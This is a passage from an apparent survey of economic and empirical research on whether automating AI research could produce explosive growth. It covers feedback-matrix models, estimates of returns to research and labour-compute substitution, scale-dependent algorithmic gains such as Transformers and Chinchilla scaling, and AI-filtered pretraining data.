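The models discussed so far hold the supply of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends the Jones model to an "innovation network", in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers.

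The links between fields form a feedback matrix, a table in which each entry gives the percentage change in one technology's rate of improvement when the level of another (or of the same one) rises by 1 per cent. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| Rate of chip improvement | +0.6% | +0.6% |

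Neither software nor chips can sustain an acceleration alone. If only software improves, each 1 per cent gain raises its rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent. That is less than 1 per cent, so its growth rate falls. If only chips improve, the rise is 0.6 per cent, so their growth rate falls too. But when both improve by 1 per cent, the rate of software improvement rises by 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 per cent and the rate of chip improvement by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 per cent, so both growth rates rise.

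The number 1.2 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. In general, it is found from the mix of gains that raises each technology's rate of improvement by the same multiple of that technology's own gain, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. In this example, the mix is equal gains in both technologies. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This extends to many technologies the condition that loop strengths must add up to more than 1.

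A shortcut for two technologies is to compare the product of their shortfalls from 1 with the product of their effects on each other. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.4, which gives 0.08. Their effects on each other give 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Since 0.24 is larger, the pair accelerates. If better chips did nothing for software, the second product would be zero and the acceleration would disappear, however much software helped chip designers. Each technology has to help the other, as Burtsev's two companies did.

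The paper applies this condition to the whole economy, including a loop in which higher output pays for more research and more compute. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the results by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive, and that automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research.

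These thresholds depend on Davidson and colleagues' choice to combine the tasks done by AI and by people with a Cobb–Douglas function. This is the case ρ = 0, the only row in the CES table without a ceiling. The 13 per cent figure therefore leaves out the bottleneck that the compute objection depends on. Davidson and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as important and show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's model of AI research leads to a similar requirement.

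Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to diverge. In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years, but that calculation again omits the bottlenecks.

### The revenue loop

AI can also add to its own compute by earning money. Cunningham and colleagues use the eigenvalue condition to work out when this would sustain an acceleration. Written with single letters for the elasticities, their condition is

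e·c/β + y·(t + d) + (c·y/β)·(x + i) > 1

Here c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, e is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic improvement, and y is the effect of capability on output, which can mean one company's revenue or the whole economy's. t and d are the effects of training compute and data on capability, and x and i are the effects of experimental and inference compute on the rate of algorithmic improvement.

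The first term is the software loop. The second is the revenue loop that runs through training compute and data. The last covers spending on research compute, which helps find better algorithms.

With the invented values β = 0.5, c = t = 0.8, e = 0.4, d = 0.2, y = 0.25 and x + i = 0.5, the three terms are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.2. Each is well below 1, but they add up to 1.09, so with revenue included, a software loop that would have stalled becomes part of a self-sustaining acceleration. If the other numbers stay the same, this acceleration requires 1 per cent more capability to bring in more than 0.2 per cent more revenue. That condition could fail if AI got better mainly at optimising algorithms and not at work that customers pay for.

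The condition also assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to spending, so a company with 1 per cent more revenue adds them 1 per cent faster. That may hold for one company but not for the whole industry, because when chip factories are running at capacity, some of the extra money only raises chip prices. If 1 per cent more spending bought 0.5 per cent more chips and data, the two revenue terms in the example would halve and the total would fall to 0.87.

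Companies can also spend money before they earn it. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors provide most of the funds AI companies spend, so y could instead measure how much a gain in capability adds to a company's budget, counting both revenue and fundraising. Investors who expect large profits can strengthen the loop long before the sales arrive, and weaken it just as quickly if they change their minds.

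Cunningham and colleagues calculate that today's feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, but their calculation covers only the software loop. They left out the revenue terms for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Adding those terms would require estimates of five more elasticities, including the effect of AI capability on output, for which they found little direct evidence.

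## Estimates from past research: how fast returns diminish and whether compute limits labour

The growth models depend mainly on the returns to research, r, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Nobody has yet observed a fully automated research workforce, so economists estimate both from years in which people did the research.

### Measuring the returns to research

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency (the inverse of the computing it needs to play at a given strength) grew by about 55 per cent a year. The number of tests its developers ran each day, the measure of research effort, grew by 23 per cent a year.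 Dividing the two gives an r of 2.4.

They fitted the full Jones equation to 255 measurements and got an r of only 0.83. The simple division assumes that the growth in testing could sustain 55 per cent growth in efficiency indefinitely, while the fitted equation attributes much of that growth to early gains that were easier to find. With the fitted values, 23 per cent more testing each year would eventually sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency. The standard error is 0.15, so even this estimate, from their best data, is not reliably below 1.

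American productivity and the number of American researchers both rose so steadily between 1948 and 2014 that the 67 years of data amount to only about three independent observations for separating λ (how well research divides among more people) from β (how fast ideas get harder to find). The data fit an r of about 0.25, but Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

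For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. They then used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
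|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the intervals include values below 1. The interval for logic solvers does not, but their doubling time is a very rough estimate. It combines another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for chips.

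Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave the most weight to the estimate for computer vision because that field is closest to frontier AI. They raised it by up to a factor of two for improvements made after pretraining, and plausibly by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because compute had grown throughout the period studied but would stay fixed in a software loop. These adjustments are judgments, and together they affect the result more than the original measurement does.

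They also made a rough check using algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm family became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which implies an r of 4. They advise taking this figure "with an especially large grain of salt", since programming jobs are a poor measure of research on algorithms.

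### From r to a timetable

Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 survey, and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models in 2025. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above 1, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

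Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays the same and that compute, data and slow experiments never limit progress.

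The timetable is less certain than the estimate of r behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research staff more than doubles the pace of progress, although duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. The data can't correct this, because a single average rate of improvement helps constrain the ratio of λ to β but barely constrains either one alone. In computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years if λ were 1 and about three if it were 0.6. Chan and colleagues also start from today's pace and leave out any immediate jump when AI takes over the research. Including such a jump would shorten all of these times.

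### What the records leave out

Ho and Whitfill distrust their own estimates. Counting authors in one field misses ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, modern language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, which owe much to computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper to the count would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language models.

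The direction of the error depends on how fast the missing research grew. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute probably grew more slowly in academia than at AI companies. If so, counting academic research would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

A more serious problem is that researchers had more compute every year. If larger experiments produced some of the gains credited to additional researchers, the estimate of r is too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues add that some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured software progress may have depended on training runs getting larger.

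Ho and Whitfill made a separate estimate that counts compute as a research input. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year, its staff by about 2.3, and the efficiency of language models by about 3. They assumed that compute accounts for two thirds of research costs and weighted the two inputs accordingly, which gives an r of about 0.96, slightly below 1.

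That figure applies when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, the same weighting means that 1 per cent more labour adds only a third of a per cent to total research effort, so all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates have to be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the software loop slows down. Their correction is larger than Eth and Davidson's, which halves r.

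The correction assumes that a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed amount of experimentation. If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues, the same chips can support more experiments and the correction is too large. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends partly on how well labour and compute can replace each other, which a count of researchers doesn't measure.

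Another problem is that almost all of these estimates measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the compute needed to run one. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers such a model is worth.

### How fast software is improving

Any error in the estimated rate of software progress carries over into r. In the simple division, r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency. With the same growth in research effort, r would roughly double if software improved tenfold each year instead of threefold, and would fall by more than a third if it improved only twofold.

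Published rates vary far more than that, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 times | Compute needed to pretrain language models to a given level of performance, 2012–2023 |
| Later Epoch AI estimate used by Chan and colleagues | about 6 times | Training compute needed for a given level of capability across many benchmarks |
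| Best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter essay | about 10 times | All training compute, including post-training |
| Claims about catch-up progress | 16 to 60 times | Compute needed to match a capability that some model already has |

The threefold figure is best read as a measure of past progress. Eth and Davidson report it as a doubling every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, and it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. They compared it with an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality had halved every 3.6 months. Some of that decline came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so they settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running models, a fourfold gain each year.

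The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times a year around its best guess. The published estimates it collects for pretraining have error bars from 1.1 to 300 times. Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify, and a few of the lines imply absurd rates such as 30,000 times a year.

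Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, which uses more data but depends on that model being right. One such analysis assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which Whitfill has argued could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. A simpler comparison suggests a lower rate, an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge.

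The highest rates are the least relevant to a software loop because they reflect catching up. A developer that is behind can train its model using a stronger existing one, which a company at the frontier can't do. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of BERT, an older language model, with about 3 per cent as much training compute. Rapid catch-up makes a given level of AI cheaper and lets rivals close the gap, but it doesn't show that the leading company could advance just as quickly.

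Better data may account for much of the progress at the frontier as well. If efficiency rose tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but their designs don't differ enough to explain such a gap. The essay attributes much of it to filtered and synthetic data, and some to algorithms that save more compute in larger training runs. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data. An estimate of r that counts only researchers leaves this spending out of the inputs but includes its results in the output, so it overstates the productivity of research labour.

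### Can researchers replace compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first direct estimate of how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will use much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. Whitfill and Wu estimated the size of this response with the equation

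ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage, p is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The constant differs between companies.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was 2.58. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a lack of chips would not cap the pace of research.

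Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments close in size to a frontier training run. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, so it doesn't rise if both grow at the same rate. In this version, the estimated elasticity, σ, was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

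The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. An hour on a chip of given power became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Wages also became a smaller share of companies' spending. If compute is the right input, companies shifted spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. If experiments are the right input, companies shifted spending towards something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

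The choice determines whether a software-only explosion is plausible. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, the usual condition that r exceed 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because progress would then keep accelerating even with a fixed human staff.

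The data don't show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate in Cunningham and colleagues that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute suggests a very different ratio. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimate of σ would not change, because it depends only on changes over time. But if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, both results could be wrong.

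The constant ratio is a bigger problem for the experiments version, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the equation can't measure the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu warn that this result in particular could be badly wrong. They also point out that if the compute version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, yet σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is only weak evidence against the compute version, because research compute is by construction a third of training compute, so the added variable contains most of what the equation is trying to explain.

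The estimate from the compute version also depends on how Whitfill and Wu price chips. When they calculate the price another way, σ falls to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but that result is above 1. In the equally weighted formula from the previous section, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap the pace of research at about 300 times today's. The estimate from the experiments version stays close to or below zero in all their checks, but those checks all depend on training compute in the same way.

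Even if the records were perfect, companies may have bought more compute because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them, not because compute had become cheaper relative to staff. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate these causes by using local wages to predict what each company had to pay its staff, and got similar results. But the sample covers only four companies during a single boom in compute.

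Small experiments could ease the limit that compute places on research. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If such small runs are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this is a one-time gain unless AI researchers keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

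### Data and experiments that could narrow the range

AI companies already have some of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experimental compute and the compute that runs AIs doing research. The spending figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio with actual data.

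Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing records, and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that companies expand at the same time. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much each contributes. If most of the gains come from data, they think a software explosion is less likely.

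Such experiments would still cover only a small part of the change in the labour-to-compute ratio that full automation could bring. Testing an algorithm at the frontier also requires a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations outside the leading AI companies can afford.

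## Training experiments: do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

The growth models assume that better algorithms multiply effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. But some algorithms may help mainly as training runs grow. A software loop on a fixed stock of chips could then stall however many AI researchers it had, because their discoveries would need more compute than the company owns. Past progress is a poor test of this because algorithms improved while training runs grew. Experiments can separate the effects of algorithms and scale by training models with old and new algorithms on the same amounts of compute.

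Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated algorithmic gains in language model pretraining at about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind those gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Gundlach and colleagues measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. They write this gain as a function, f(T), whereas earlier studies usually gave a single number. If the old method trains with compute T, the new method needs only T/f(T) to do as well. If f(T) is the same at every scale, the innovation works like the multiplier in the growth models. If f(T) rises with T, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a company gains more from it by training with more compute.

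### Small gains in small models

The study began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one part of a system to see what it contributes. The test model had only 3.6 million weights and was a Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models. The researchers reversed one modern feature at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (the error in its predictions).

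| Innovation | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| An optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to mark the position of each token (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the leading design for language before the Transformer), gives 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Similarly, reversing four of the newer features together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine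 might run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. But the size of the shortfall depends on the method. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from lines fitted through many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 5.9 and 2.7.

Including published estimates for three innovations that the study didn't test raises the total to about 76. The innovations are mixture of experts (networks that use only some of their weights for each token), better training data, and better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. A factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

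### Transformers against LSTMs

Scale-dependent innovations could account for the missing factor, because an innovation with a modest effect in a tiny model could have a huge effect in a frontier model. To look for such innovations, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 calculations, by the usual rule of six calculations per weight per token.

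They then fitted a curve to the best results from 10^16 calculations upwards:

loss = 1.9 + a · T^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

Because the exponents differ, the gap between the designs widens as the target gets stricter. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The exponents imply that moving from the looser target to the stricter one multiplies the compute needed by about 27 for a Transformer and about 100 for an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

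Even the figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM reaches the stricter target at roughly 8 × 10^17 calculations, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10^17 by the six-calculation rule. The difference in slope is better established than the size of the gap at any particular target.

Most innovations showed no such effect. A Transformer without the four newer features had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the slope.

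### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent innovation changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. By their rule, a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow at about the same rate, so each should roughly triple with ten times the compute. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model in that paper.

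Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting Kaplan's mistake using published formulas instead of running new experiments. By their equation, the gain grows with the amount of training computation: there is almost none at 10^19 calculations, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

The researchers then extended all their results to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, switching to Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7-fold, and all the scale-independent innovations together give 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, it is fairest to compare their logarithms. On that measure, the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain and Chinchilla scaling for 16 per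 cent, or 88 per cent together. In a run of 10^16 calculations, all the innovations together would give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to hardware in ten years.

### Limits of the reconstruction

The reconstruction extrapolates curves from models with fewer than 30 million weights to training runs about 65,000 times larger than the largest one in the study, so small errors in slope greatly affect the estimated gain. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 calculations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain throughout this range, so their share is more certain than the total.

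That share also depends on how far the study extrapolates the curves. An earlier version extrapolated them to 2 × 10^23 calculations, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gave the share as 91 per cent in its summary of that version.

The LSTM curve may understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. It's also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, so the gain from abandoning it is partly hypothetical.

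The study also includes no experiments with different datasets, and its 3,360-fold figure excludes improvements in data quality. Better data could account for some of the 6.5-fold gap between that figure and the 22,000-fold estimate the study was meant to explain. Anson Ho, who led the work on the 22,000-fold estimate, points out in an essay for Epoch AI that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. He gives the new study considerable weight but is wary of relying on a single paper that extrapolates so far.

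The study also stops in 2023. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) listed more than a dozen later techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the study didn't test. The commenter also credited one new optimiser, Muon, with a twofold gain alone. One of the study's authors replied that these techniques matter but fall outside the period the paper tries to explain.

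### Measured progress without new inventions

If most gains are scale-dependent, the measured rate of software progress doesn't show how quickly researchers make discoveries. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and invents nothing afterwards. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger in 2025-sized training runs than in 2018-sized ones, algorithms measured against LSTMs will still appear to improve by 39 per cent a year over that period.

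The choice of baseline can create or remove a trend. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that the 2024 estimate contains this error, because its data include models from different years with similar amounts of compute. A statistical analysis could therefore in principle separate the effect of new ideas from that of larger training runs. The commenter conceded that time and compute were so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Ho accepts most of the criticism and writes that nearly all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about where the gains came from.

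A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for a software loop. Suppose a company had owned 2023-sized compute since 2017, when the Transformer appeared. By the study's accounting, better pretraining algorithms after the Transformer would have made it about ten times (3.7 × 2.6) as efficient by 2023, a gain of about 1.5 times a year. If a yearly gain of 1.5 replaced the usual 3 and research effort grew at the same rate, the estimated returns to research, r, would fall by nearly two thirds, which would take most published estimates below 1. The calculation is pessimistic because it leaves out better data and everything after pretraining.

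### A loop that runs out of compute

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how scale dependence could stop a software loop. The usual assumption is that capability, C, equals A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. The units in this example are arbitrary:

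| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With compute (T) fixed at 100, a tenfold improvement in algorithms at first makes the AI ten times as capable. Once capability reaches T², or 10,000, even a 10,000-fold improvement adds nothing. The core feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, then has a strength of zero. More chips would restart progress. Doubling compute to 200 quadruples capability, because the company can also use algorithms it had already discovered.

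The experiments undermine the formula C = A · T for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and Cunningham and colleagues write that the results show "conclusively" that it is wrong. But the experiments don't show a hard ceiling like the one in this model. On the fitted curves, the Transformer is better than the LSTM at every scale in the study, though the size of its advantage varies. A new design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM could give a company a large gain immediately, without more chips. To keep accelerating on fixed compute, however, the company would need a steady supply of such inventions, and the study found only two large scale-dependent gains in eleven years.

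### Did growing compute steer the research?

Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than anyone owned, and no way to test them. Few people at well-funded companies had reason to get the most out of small runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers, human or AI, could instead look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount, as university labs already do to some extent.

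The history of Chinchilla scaling fits this account, because researchers corrected Kaplan's error fairly soon after it became worth correcting. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years partly because the error did little harm until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that holds scale fixed. Since 2024, contestants have competed to train a language model with 124 million active weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They document every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analysed the human records and found that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer calculations. Using the chips more fully made training only about 1.1 times faster.

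The total gain was roughly thirtyfold. Gundlach treats the speedrun contest as a proxy for progress since GPT-2 and spreads this gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.6 times a year. The earlier study implies almost the same rate, 1.58 times a year, for runs of about 10^18 calculations, and Gundlach calls the match suspicious. But between 2019 and 2023, the only years both analyses cover, the experiments account for a gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun trend implies 6.77 times.

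The contestants made the whole gain in about two years, presumably with help from ideas that others had already published, so spreading it over seven years also understates how fast they worked. This supports the view that researchers can find large savings at a fixed scale when they have a reason to look. Gundlach thinks training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before progress levels off, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the architecture.

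The record also shows little scale dependence. Gains were similar in the contest's medium division, which uses models of about 350 million weights, and in a test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, though they were slightly larger in the smallest model. However, the contest rewards tricks that suit one model and one target. Its founder, Keller Jordan, expects that some won't work in larger models, so a thirtyfold gain here doesn't mean a frontier company could train its models thirty times more cheaply.

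### Can small runs predict large ones?

A shortage of compute would matter less if researchers could use small experiments to find which methods work best at the frontier. This is sometimes possible. OpenAI, for example, forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The LSTM experiments are also encouraging, because the final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips and the Transformer's steeper curve was already visible in models thousands of times smaller than today's. A researcher who compared slopes instead of single results could have seen that its advantage would grow. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won.

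Kaplan's rule, however, suggests that small experiments can mislead. It was a prediction from small training runs, and it may have led many developers to train models that were too large for their data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to details such as which weights he counted. Ho adds that some techniques would have looked useless in small models. Training on human feedback and training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, yet both became important in much larger models. He also cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and says that many innovations work well at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

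Better predictions would reduce the compute researchers use on failed ideas, but they can't replace the compute a scale-dependent method needs in its final training run. In the model with C = min(A, T) · T, a company with a perfect forecast would know which algorithm to use once it had more chips, but its capability would stay at T² until then.

### Gains after pretraining

The study measures only how efficiently models learn to predict text, but much recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. Ho's essay lists earlier estimates of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training innovations. Such gains could keep a software loop going after pretraining algorithms stop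 improving.

Algorithmic gains in post-training may also depend on scale. Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, as the Transformer did in pretraining. Nobody has published enough data on post-training compute to show whether this is typical.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support a plausible argument for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Ho leans against an explosion. He sees several ways around the shortage of compute, including many scale-independent innovations with big gains, a new design that scales much better, and better data or training tasks. But he suspects the algorithmic routes are hard, because otherwise researchers would already have found such innovations. He gives about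 a 15 per cent chance that automated research could produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, near the low end of Davidson's 10 to 40 per cent for a similar gain.

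## Pretraining experiments: language models that filter and rewrite training text

Experiments on data change only the training text and keep the model design and the number of training tokens fixed, whereas the experiments on scale changed the algorithm and kept the text the same. The data experiments measure how much a company gains by letting AI select or rewrite its training text. A few also test whether a better AI selects or rewrites text better, which a feedback loop would require.

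### Filtering the web

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Having a large model judge every page would cost too much, so developers have it grade a sample and then train a small classifier to predict its grades.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used this method in *The FineWeb Datasets* at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. They started with 96 snapshots of the web and used simple rules to remove adult pages, non-English text and repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot cut this to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, then graded about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The researchers trained a classifier on these grades, scored the whole collection with it, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which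 became the 1.3-trillion-token dataset FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched one trained on Matrix, another open dataset, after almost ten times fewer training tokens.

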